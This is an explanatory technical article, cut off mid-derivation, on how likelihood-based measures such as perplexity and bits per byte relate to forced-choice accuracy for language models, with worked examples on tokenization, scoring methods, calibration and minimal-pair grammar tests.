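# Likelihood scores and forced-choice accuracy for generative models: why they disagree and which to trust

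## How the two measurements are made

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns the statistical patterns in a body of data, such as text, images or recorded speech, and can then produce new data of the same kind. Researchers evaluate these models in two main ways. They measure how much probability the model gives to real data it was not trained on, or they ask it questions with fixed lists of options and count how often it picks the right one. A model that gives more probability to real data usually answers more questions correctly too. When it does not, anyone choosing between two models needs to know what each number measures. Language models are the easiest to start with because they compute a probability for each piece of a text in turn.

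### Probabilities, loss and perplexity

A language model predicts how a text will continue. It processes text as tokens, which are often whole words but can be parts of words or single characters. Developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe the usual method, which starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The program that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer, and different developers use different ones.

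Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so every token gets a probability above zero and the probabilities add up to 1. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might give 0.30 to "are", 0.10 to "is", and spread the other 0.60 over all other tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single run over an existing text gives a full set of probabilities at every position. The evaluator then looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position, without the model having to generate any text.

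Multiplying these probabilities together gives the sequence likelihood, the probability of the whole string:

P(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token N | tokens 1 to N−1)

The product shrinks very fast. A thousand tokens at a probability of 0.1 each come to 10 to the power −1000, which is too small for a computer's ordinary number format. Evaluators therefore add up logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the loss is the average over the text with its sign reversed:

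loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token N | tokens 1 to N−1)]

perplexity = e to the power of the loss

Lower loss and lower perplexity are both better. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Ueberla, 1994) illustrates perplexity with a language of four symbols, a, b, c and d. An uninformed model gives each symbol a probability of 1/4, so the string "bddad" has a sequence likelihood of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.00098. The loss is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats per symbol, and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting the text is as hard as guessing among four equally likely symbols. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

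Serrano and colleagues give two reasons why researchers have generally not tested models by counting how often the top guess is the real next word. For many applications, ranking the right word second or third is just as good, and early models guessed wrong so often that their error rates were all close to 1 and so useless for comparison. Perplexity takes into account the probability the model gives the right word, whatever its rank. Training also minimises it, so developers have the figure from the start. However, it depends heavily on the test text. It is low on text that resembles the training data, and can be near 1 on text that was in the training data if the model has memorised it.

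### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Loss and perplexity are averages per token, and two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes of text (a plain English letter takes one byte). Model B has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and its tokens average 5 bytes. Model B has the higher loss per token but the lower loss per byte, 0.44 nats compared with 0.50 for model A.

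| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, nats per token | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Average bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens in a text of 1,000,000 bytes | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Total loss on that text, nats | 500,000 | 440,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Model A looks better on loss and on perplexity, yet model B gives the text a far higher probability. B makes fewer and harder predictions, and the per-token average penalises it for that. The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte divides by the length of the text in bytes and converts nats to bits (1 bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats):

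bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Differences between tokenizers can change how real models rank. Taylor and McCoy ran 18 models over WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and rescaled every perplexity to the token count of Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer. This rescaling ranks models on a given text in the same order as bits per byte. Mixtral 8x7B originally had a lower perplexity than Gemma 3 27B, 4.10 against 4.74, but after rescaling Gemma was ahead, 4.90 against 4.99. Mixtral's tokenizer had split the articles into 13.8 percent more tokens than Llama 3's. The reversal is narrow and rests on one collection of text, but tokenization accounted for all of Mixtral's original lead of 0.64.

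*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a controlled comparison of 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, found that smaller vocabularies ranked better on perplexity in every language, because a smaller vocabulary splits text into more tokens that are each easier to predict. The same experiments showed that bits per byte allows a fair comparison between tokenizers within one language but not between languages. A character takes one byte in the Latin alphabet and typically three in Khmer, and the extra bytes lower the figure even when the model predicts the text no better.

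Bits per byte also does not remove the tokenizer's influence on the model itself. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) calls it "a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity", but also cites evidence that a string can become up to 17 times as probable when the vocabulary holds it as one token instead of two. Bits per byte therefore scores a model together with its tokenizer, which is reasonable because the two are always used together. Document length can also affect the comparison. Evaluators commonly split a document that exceeds the model's maximum input into separate chunks, and Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that this favours models with longer maximum inputs, because they start predicting from an empty context less often.

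### Forced-choice tests and three ways to score them

In a forced-choice test, the model must choose one of a fixed set of options, and accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Random guessing scores 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four. Many grammar tests use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 such pairs for English, for example "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A sentence's probability depends on its length and how common its words are, as well as on its grammar. The two sentences in a pair have roughly the same length and vocabulary, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

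The scoring method determines which option counts as the model's choice. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options Sydney and Canberra, likelihood comparison appends each option to the question separately, adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and takes the option with the higher total. The two options never appear in the same prompt. Many papers call this cloze scoring, while *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it string scoring.

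Every extra token adds a negative number to the total, so the method favours short options. Biderman and colleagues list the usual corrections: divide by the number of tokens, divide by the number of bytes, or subtract the option's log-probability without the question. A correction can change the answer. If a two-token option totals −4.0 and a three-token option −4.5, the plain total favours the shorter option, while the average per token (−2.0 against −1.5) favours the longer. Even a well-known test may be scored in more than one way for this reason. Warstadt and colleagues compare the total log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, whereas *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) scores the same pairs by log-probability per token.

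Option-letter scoring lists the options in the prompt with labels, such as "A. Sydney" and "B. Canberra", and picks the letter with the higher probability as the next token. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues for this method on the grounds that likelihood comparison mixes up how likely a string is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of English. Scoring a single letter mostly avoids this problem, and the model can compare the options with one another. However, the model must be able to connect each letter with its option. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, cite findings that small models often cannot do this, and that language models tend to favour particular letters or positions.

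Generated-answer scoring lets the model write freely and reads the choice from the text, so researchers have to decide how to read it. Tsvilodub and colleagues sorted answers of up to 50 tokens by hand. For answers that include step-by-step reasoning, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) takes the last explicit answer or, failing that, the last standalone letter, and treats the item as unusable if there is neither. Many commercial models can only be scored from generated answers because their interfaces do not reveal the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, therefore scores models with public weights by likelihood comparison and closed models by their generated answers. On such a test, part of any gap between the two kinds of model comes from the difference in scoring method.

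### One pair, step by step

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" to show why agreement between subject and verb can be hard for a model: the verb must match "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". Consider a pair made up of the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and a faulty copy that has "is" in place of "are". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 0.30 to "are" and 0.10 to "is", and that every other token has the same probability in both sentences. In the difference between the two log-likelihoods the other tokens cancel, which leaves

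margin = ln 0.30 − ln 0.10 = −1.20 + 2.30 = 1.10 nats

The margin is the log-probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong option. It is positive exactly when the model's choice is right, and here it means that the right sentence is three times as probable as the wrong one. (What Warstadt and colleagues call confidence is the size of this difference without its sign.)

The assumption about the other tokens is guaranteed to hold only for those before the verb, which have identical contexts in both sentences and so must have equal probabilities. The tokens after the verb can differ in probability because they follow different verbs. If "on the table" were four times as probable after "is" as after "are", the margin would fall to ln 3 − ln 4, about −0.29, and the model would fail the item even though it gave the right verb the higher probability. Linzen and colleagues avoid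 the problem by comparing only the two verb forms. Warstadt and colleagues tried both methods on the same material and got broadly similar overall results, but Transformer-XL did much worse on several kinds of grammatical agreement when the comparison covered whole sentences.

Between the model's output and a line in an accuracy table there are three conversions.

1. Log-probability to probability: −1.20 becomes 0.30. Nothing disappears on a single item, since the logarithm brings the original number back. Averaging over many items is another matter. A right answer with a probability of 0.001 and one with a probability of 0.000001 add almost the same, practically nothing, to an average probability, while the second costs twice as much in log terms (13.8 nats against 6.9). Average probability thus hides the difference between a bad miss and a catastrophic one.
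2. Probability to share among the options: 0.30 becomes 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The absolute level disappears here. A model that gave 0.0003 to "are" and 0.0001 to "is" would have the same share of 0.75 and the same margin, although its loss on the verb would be 8.1 nats and not 1.2. Abbas and colleagues warn that the share is a normalised score and not a probability the model itself assigned, so any check of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the model is right, depends on how the evaluator did the dividing.
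3. Share to right or wrong: 0.75 becomes 1. The size of the lead disappears. A share of 0.51 and a share of 0.99 both count as one correct answer, and a share of 0.49 counts for nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues have measured the same steps on real models. Loss is computed before any of these conversions. It uses the log-probability of the text that occurred, so the 0.10 on "is" affects it only by reducing the probability available for "are".

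### Two kinds of disagreement

Suppose that a different model gives 0.40 to "are" and 0.50 to "is". Its loss on the verb is 0.92 nats, against 1.20 for the model above, so it predicts the real sentence better. But its margin is −0.22, so it picks the wrong sentence. A ranking disagreement occurs when, over a whole test, the model with the lower loss also has the lower forced-choice accuracy. It requires at least two models, or two versions of one model, and it can happen because the wrong options affect accuracy but have no direct effect on loss.

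Speech recognition researchers met the problem decades ago. Older recognisers combine an acoustic model, which proposes words that fit the sound, with a language model, which helps to pick among them. In Ueberla's example, "peach" and "teach" sound alike, but the preceding words "He ate the" should be enough to choose "peach". The language model's task is therefore very close to a forced-choice test, but its developers tuned it on perplexity. Ueberla reported in 1994 that perplexity had tracked recognition accuracy in the large majority of cases, though in rare cases the model with the higher perplexity recognised speech better. He suspected that the gap between likely and unlikely words, which is essentially a margin, mattered more than the absolute probabilities.

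Ueberla's *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* reports that many changes to a model improve perplexity considerably but speech recognition hardly at all. It offers a replacement measure that tracked recognition accuracy more closely in a small proof-of-concept experiment. Chelba's *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) goes further and calls the correlation between perplexity and recognition accuracy poor. The explanation is that perplexity rates a model on correct text, whereas a recogniser needs a model that can tell correct text from plausible rivals. How often the two measures disagree is therefore disputed, and probably depends on how close the rivals are to the correct text.

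A scoring disagreement, which involves no loss figure, occurs when two scoring methods give different results for the same model on the same questions. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on school science questions from the harder part of the ARC benchmark, using two formats. Falcon-7B got 40.2 percent right by likelihood comparison and 25.9 percent when the prompt listed lettered options. Mixtral 8x7B did better with lettered options, getting 81.3 percent right compared with 56.7 percent by likelihood comparison. No constant correction would turn one kind of score into the other, and no method suits every model best. Among the four models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested, option letters worked best for three and free generation for the fourth.

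The choice of scoring method can also reverse a conclusion about a change to a model. Abbas and colleagues compressed a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, by storing its numbers at lower precision, and tested it before and after on 2,000 items that each pair a correct answer with an invented one. Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they compared the answers' average likelihood per token, made no significant difference (+0.8) when they compared total likelihood, and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points when they scored option letters. Similarly, a finding that a model with lower loss has lower accuracy depends on the scoring method, and may vanish under a different one.

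## What the mathematics allows

A model can have a lower loss than its rival and still choose the wrong option, for three reasons. The loss averages over many tokens that don't affect the choice, it depends on the model's confidence as well as which option it prefers, and it doesn't directly account for the wrong options. Any one of these can reverse a ranking. A low enough loss does guarantee right answers, but the guarantee is weak when the options are close. The examples below use invented numbers.

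### Averaging over tokens that do not decide anything

Suppose models C and D both score a minimal pair of 20-token sentences that differ only in the last token. For each model, the first 19 tokens cancel in the margin between the two sentences, but they contribute 19 of the 20 terms in the loss on the right sentence.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the 19 shared tokens, nats | 2.0 | 1.9 |
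| Probability of the right last token | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the wrong last token | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Loss on the right last token, nats | 1.204 | 2.303 |
| Average loss over 20 tokens, nats | 1.960 | 1.920 |
| Margin, nats | +1.10 | −1.10 |

Model D has the lower loss but picks the wrong sentence. It gains 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 nats on the shared tokens and loses only 1.1 on the token that determines the choice. With an advantage of 0.1 nats per shared token, D has the lower loss once the sentence reaches 12 tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an advantage of 0.0011 nats per shared token would be enough. This is why Fang and colleagues blame averaging for the poor match between perplexity and performance on long texts.

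Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that averaging can hide a failure almost completely. The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, studied a copying task. The model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, and must then write out the same string. Their proof covers decoder-only transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models, in which the processing of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. It rests on four assumptions:

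- The model has compact position embeddings, meaning that the numbers it uses to mark where a token stands stay within a fixed range however long the text gets. Most methods in common use meet this condition.
- The model always outputs the most probable token (greedy decoding).
- There is an endless string of bits that the model copies correctly at whatever length one cuts it off, and at every step it gives the right bit a probability above 1/2 by at least some fixed amount.
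- The model's log-probabilities cannot fall below a fixed floor, so a single wrong bit costs a limited number of nats.

Under the first assumption, a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) applies. For any tolerance, however small, one can change some positive fraction of a prompt's tokens, leaving the last token alone, without moving any output probability by more than that tolerance. The fraction depends on the model and the tolerance but not on the prompt's length, so in a long enough prompt, changing any single token other than the last keeps every output probability within the tolerance.

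The proof then takes four steps.

1. Take a string that the model copies well, say all zeros, and cut it off at N bits.
2. Flip one bit. Once N is large enough, one bit is a smaller share of the prompt than the theorem's fraction. Both prompts end in the stop symbol, as the theorem requires.
3. The output probabilities for the changed prompt are now nearly the same as for the original one. At every step the model still gives more than 1/2 to the bit from the original string, so it writes out the original string, which is wrong in one place.
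4. Work out the loss on the changed string. At N − 1 positions the correct bit is the same as before, and its probability has barely moved. At the flipped position the loss is large, but the floor limits it and the average divides it by N.

As N grows, the model's loss on the string it gets wrong approaches its loss on the string it gets right. For a model that copies with complete certainty, both losses go to zero.

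Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each bit of the original string, whichever prompt it has read. Its loss on the original string is 0.0010 nats per bit. On the changed string, the flipped bit has a probability of 0.001 and adds 6.9 nats, raising the average loss to 0.0079 over 1,000 bits or 0.0017 over 10,000. The theorem compares two strings under one model, but the example extends easily to a ranking disagreement, which needs two models on one string. A second model that copied the changed string perfectly but gave each bit a probability of only 0.90 would have a loss of 0.105, thirteen times that of the first model, which gets the 1,000-bit string wrong.

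Veličković and colleagues compute the loss at each step given the model's own earlier output, whereas an ordinary loss uses the correct text. This changes little, because with the correct text the theorem fails to apply at only one more position, the one just after the flipped bit, and the floor limits the loss there too.

The assumption of greedy decoding matters more. If a model samples its output and gives each bit of an N-bit original string a probability of at least 1 − g, the chance that it writes a different string is at most about N × g. With a probability of 0.999 per bit, that limit is 10 percent for 100 bits, so the model is still very likely to fail by reproducing the original string. For 1,000 bits the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. For the result to hold over long strings, a sampling model must give each original bit a probability extremely close to 1.

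The researchers checked the result on a small transformer trained only to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model that they prompted to copy. The original string was all zeros and the changed one ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, both models' output probabilities for the two strings drew closer together, the probability of copying the changed string correctly fell sharply, and the two losses converged. Gemma's curves were noisy because the model sometimes ended the line or its turn too early, so the researchers drew trend lines through them.

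The proof establishes that such strings exist, but it gives neither the length at which the failure begins nor an estimate of how often anything like it happens in ordinary use. Pasten and colleagues tested current models on a prompt of 190 zeros. For every model, changing one zero left the next token the same in all 100 trials. But 0 is a reasonable prediction after 189 zeros and a single 1, so the test cannot distinguish a model that is insensitive to the change from one that takes it into account and still predicts 0. The changed string was also hand-picked, built from a string the model already copies well. Ordinary test items are not built this way and are usually short. Changing one word in "The cats annoy Tim" changes a quarter of the text, which is far from the conditions of the theorem.

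### Confidence

The loss on a forced-choice test also depends on how sure the model is. Veličković and colleagues isolate the effect with a simple case: a test with two options, and a model that gives its chosen option the same probability, 1 − g, on every item. If the model is right on a share a of the items, then

loss = −a × ln(1 − g) − (1 − a) × ln g

Model E might be right 80 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.75, while model F is right 85 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.98.

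| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Confidence | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Loss, nats | 0.507 | 0.604 |
| Loss after refitting confidence to accuracy, nats | 0.500 | 0.423 |

Model F is more accurate than Model E but has a higher loss. Each of F's errors adds 3.9 nats, compared with 1.4 for E, and errors account for nearly all of F's total. For a given accuracy, loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, and it rises faster with overconfidence than with underconfidence. F's confidence is 0.13 above its accuracy, which adds 0.181 nats to its loss. If its confidence were 0.13 below its accuracy, the mismatch would add only 0.047 nats.

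Setting the losses of two such models equal gives the accuracy that a model needs at a new confidence, 1 − g′, in order to match an old loss L:

required accuracy = (L + ln g′) ÷ (ln g′ − ln(1 − g′))

To match E at a confidence of 0.98, F would need to be right 87.5 percent of the time. Veličković and colleagues drew these equal-perplexity curves for a range of starting points. If a model is right half the time at a confidence of 0.6, a successor with a confidence of 0.8 must be right 64.6 percent of the time to match its loss. A successor that was right 60 percent of the time would be more accurate than the first model but have a worse loss. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100 percent.

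The curves can also slope the other way. A model that is right 90 percent of the time with a confidence of only 0.6 has a loss of 0.551. A model that is right 77 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a lower loss, 0.542, despite being 13 points less accurate. Veličković and colleagues conclude that perplexity tends to favour less confident models. That is right for models that are already overconfident, but among underconfident models perplexity tends to favour the more confident ones.

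Model F is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the same mismatch in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, the classifier's error on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while its test loss got worse. The paper's explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and the extra confidence does not carry over to new examples.

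The usual fix is temperature refitting, which Guo and many others call temperature scaling. It divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimize loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Model F needs a temperature of 2.24, which lowers its confidence to 0.85, and model E needs 0.79, which raises its confidence to 0.80. Their losses become 0.423 and 0.500, so the two models now rank the same by loss as by accuracy.

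Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain this by splitting any proper loss, such as log loss, into two parts. The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible refitting of the model's probabilities, and the calibration error is the loss that refitting removes. F has a refinement error of 0.423 and a calibration error of 0.181, while E has 0.500 and 0.007. The researchers observed that the two errors reach their lowest points at different stages of training, so keeping the version of a network with the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. They propose choosing the version with the lowest loss after refitting. In their idealised model, where the data for two classes follow bell curves of the same shape, the refinement error and the error rate always fall together, so ranking models by loss after refitting always matches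 ranking them by error rate.

Outside that idealised setting, the model with the lower loss can also have the lower accuracy. Suppose model G has a confidence of 0.80 on every item and is right on 80 percent of them. Model H has a confidence of 0.99 on half the items, where it is right 99 percent of the time, and 0.59 on the other half, where it is right 59 percent of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so recalibration would not remove the disagreement. G has an accuracy of 80 percent and a loss of 0.500, while H has an accuracy of 79 percent and a loss of 0.366. H's loss is lower because its predictions on the easy half are much more informative, but accuracy doesn't take confidence into account.

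*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) shows that, of two calibrated forecasts, one beats the other under every suitable scoring method only if its probabilities are more spread out in a strict sense known as the convex order. The theorem covers both two-option accuracy and log loss. Neither G's nor H's probabilities are more spread out in this sense, so the winner depends on the score.

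A second limit is that refitting the temperature can change a language model's accuracy when options have several tokens. Berta and colleagues note that refitting leaves accuracy unchanged, which is true for a classifier that makes one choice per item, but a language model applies the temperature to every token. Suppose the tokens of option X have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, those of option Y have 0.3 and 0.9, and at each step one other token has the remaining probability. Y leads by 0.27 to 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, X still has 0.25 but Y has only 0.15, so the choice flips. Refitting is safe for option letters, which are single tokens, but not for comparing the likelihoods of longer options.

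Veličković and colleagues also looked for the confidence effect in a real training run. Their task was parity, in which the model must answer 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. They chose it because the rule is simple but transformers struggle to apply it to strings longer than those they were trained on. They trained a transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 steps, and measured each copy's loss and score on new strings. On strings of familiar length, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, where −1 would be perfect agreement because low loss is good. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with higher scores tended to have higher losses. The copy with the best score on long strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

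The result fits the account of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it comes from one small model and one training run, whose saved copies are not independent of one another. Parity is also an extreme task because flipping any bit changes the answer, while few ordinary questions depend on every token. When all the copies score near 50 percent, as transformers often do on parity at new lengths, the differences between their scores are partly luck. The experiment is good evidence for distrusting loss when test data differ in kind from training data, but it doesn't show how often loss and accuracy would rank two ordinary language models differently.

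### What the loss leaves out

The loss on an item depends only on the probability of the right answer. Suppose one model gives the right answer 0.04 and a wrong option 0.05, while another gives them 0.02 and 0.01. The first model has a much lower loss, 3.22 nats compared with 3.91. But in a forced choice, it picks the wrong option, while the second model picks the right one.

This can happen only because both models give most of their probability to continuations that are not on the list, including other wordings of the same answer. The first model gives them 0.91 and the second gives them 0.97. If the two options shared all the probability, the model that gave more to the right one would have to give less to the wrong one, and a single item could not produce the conflict. So this cause affects likelihood comparison, where the options compete with every other possible string, much more than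 a test in which the evaluator rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1.

*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) describes the property behind it. A loss is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities, and local if it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. The log loss is the only loss that is both. The Brier score, which adds up squared differences over all outcomes, is proper and includes the wrong options, but it can still favor the model that answers wrongly. If the leftover probability is spread thinly, the first model, which answers wrongly, scores 0.462 and the second scores 0.480, where lower is better. Finding out which option a model prefers therefore requires comparing the options.

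Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, found that the correlation between perplexity and forced-choice accuracy varies widely from test to test. Xu compressed Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models by simplifying their internal matrices, then measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text and their accuracy on six forced-choice tests. The correlation was 0.77 for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and 0.75 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. It was 0.45 for WinoGrande, whose designers had removed items that could be solved from surface statistics, and 0.20 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

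Xu attributes the differences to what each metric measures: accuracy depends on how the options rank, while perplexity depends on the size of the probabilities. Compression can make all the options similarly less probable, which raises perplexity but leaves the ranking unchanged. Where right and wrong options are equally fluent, as in many questions of fact or logic, a general gain in fluency does little to separate them. The explanation is plausible, but six tests are too few to confirm it. BoolQ differs from HellaSwag in the number of options, the length of the scored text and the kind of knowledge involved, and we cannot tell from the correlations which of these matters.

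### When a low loss guarantees the right choice

In spite of all this, low loss and right choices do have a firm mathematical link. It starts from the fact that part of any loss is unavoidable. If a sentence really does continue with one word 55 percent of the time and another word 45 percent of the time, even a perfect model cannot get its average loss on that word below 0.688 nats. The excess loss is whatever a model pays on top of this minimum. For the log loss it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Writing q for the true probabilities and p for the model's,

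e = sum over all outcomes of q × ln(q ÷ p)

The excess e is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

Now suppose that one option is the true favourite, with a lead of t in probability over some other option. If the model ranks that other option level or higher, then its probabilities for the two options must be off by at least t in total. A result known as Pinsker's inequality turns this into a cost: the excess loss is at least half the square of the total difference in probability. Losing a lead of t therefore costs at least t²/2 nats. Put the other way round, the true favourite keeps its lead whenever

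t > √(2e)

*On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* uses this same step, and it is the core of most guarantees of this kind.

 That paper, from 2019, deals with classifiers that may decline to answer, but the argument for an ordinary choice is the same.

| True lead of the favourite | Excess loss below which the lead is safe, nats |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 |
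| 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 |

The guarantee gives very little protection when the two options are almost equally likely. If the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, a model that gives 0.49 and 0.51 picks the wrong favourite, but its excess loss is only about 0.007 nats, which raises its loss by one percent, from 0.688 to 0.695. The guarantee does not apply because the square root of 2 × 0.0072 is 0.12, which is more than the true lead of 0.10. A model that gives 0.75 and 0.25 picks the right favourite, but its excess loss is 0.094 nats, thirteen times as high.

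The same bound holds for averages over a test. A model's accuracy can fall short of the best achievable accuracy by at most √(2e), where e is now the average excess loss. An average excess of 0.02 nats allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, and a model can nearly reach that limit. If every item has two answers with true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a model that always gives the more likely answer a probability just under 0.50 has an excess loss of just over 0.02 nats. It is right 40 percent of the time, while the best achievable accuracy is 60 percent.

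Switching to another loss would not help much. Bao and Takatsu proved that, for a broad class of proper losses, the gap between true and estimated probabilities cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. More test data would not help either. The 2025 review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* points out that different proper losses can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

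The theory guarantees that loss and error rate agree in the limit. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) states formally that a model whose loss is nearly the lowest possible also has an error rate that is nearly the lowest possible. This guarantee does not cover comparisons between two models that are both some way from the lowest possible loss. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) states that its bounds cannot prove that the network with the lower loss has the lower error, because they limit the error only from above.

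The guarantee is hard to apply to language models for two further reasons. First, nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text, so nobody can measure the excess loss. An evaluator who sees a loss of 1.92 nats per token can't tell how much of it was unavoidable. Second, the guarantee works with differences in probability, which are minute for whole sentences. If a sentence has a true probability of one in ten billion, its lead over a rival cannot be larger than that, and the model's excess loss over the whole string would have to be below 5 × 10⁻²¹ nats to guarantee that the model preserves the lead. The guarantee is useful for choices between single tokens, or between options whose probabilities the evaluator has rescaled to add up to 1, but it is practically useless for comparing the likelihoods of raw sentences.

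### When the right answer is the less probable string

Even a perfect predictor can fail a forced-choice test. It is guaranteed to favor the option that is most probable in the data, but the test's author may have marked a different one as correct. Guo and colleagues note that the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so a perfect predictor of text reproduces what people write, including their mistakes.

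Suppose that in some collection of text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 50 percent of the time, "Canberra" 40 percent and something else 10 percent. A model with these probabilities has the lowest possible loss and answers "Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" 0.45, "Sydney" 0.40 and everything else 0.15 has a loss 0.024 nats higher but answers correctly. Further training on the same text would lower the second model's loss and change its answer to "Sydney".

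A correct option may be less probable than a wrong one because the wrong one is a popular error, or because the correct one uses a rare word, has more tokens or describes an unusual event. In all these cases the loss and the test measure different things, so a disagreement between them does not mean that either measurement is wrong.

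## Experiments with matched sentence pairs

Linguists use minimal pairs so that rare words and unusual events don't determine the result of a grammar test. This works only if the two sentences match in meaning as well as in length and vocabulary.

BLiMP, the English collection, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set covers one kind of contrast. A program generated the sentences by filling handwritten templates with words from a vocabulary labelled with grammatical features. Many of the sentences are odd, but the two sentences in a pair are usually odd in the same way.

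The labels are imperfect. Warstadt and colleagues collected 20 human judgments on each of 335 pairs, five from every set. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which presents a Romanian counterpart, reports that the majority agreed with the label on 96.4 percent of these pairs, and that individual raters agreed in 88.6 percent of their judgments. About 12 pairs therefore lacked majority support, so a gap of two or three points between models near the top of the scale may have little to do with grammar. The Romanian set is much smaller, with about ten handwritten pairs per construction, and 50 to 56 native speakers judged every item.

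### Messages and errors

Researchers used likelihood comparison on minimal pairs for years with only an informal justification. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out a formal one. In their framework a writer first has a message to express, and then either expresses it according to the rules of the language or makes an error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

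P(s) = sum over all messages m of P(m) × [P(no error | m) × P(s | m, no error) + P(error | m) × P(s | m, error)]

A few assumptions turn this into something usable.

1. Each message has exactly one correct sentence. (Two correct wordings of the same event count as two messages.) A correct sentence therefore gets nearly all its probability from its own message, and very little from errors that people make while expressing other messages. If errors are rare, P(s) ≈ P(m).
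2. An error has roughly the same small probability, ε, whatever the message. If there are K different errors to make, any particular one has a probability of about ε ÷ K, and a particular combination of two has about (ε ÷ K)².
3. An ungrammatical sentence s′ is not the correct sentence for any message, so all its probability comes from errors. Most of it comes from the neighbouring messages, those whose correct sentence is a single error away: P(s′) ≈ (ε ÷ K) × P(neighbouring messages).

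Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the margin between the two sentences:

margin ≈ ln(K ÷ ε) + ln(P(m) ÷ P(neighbouring messages))

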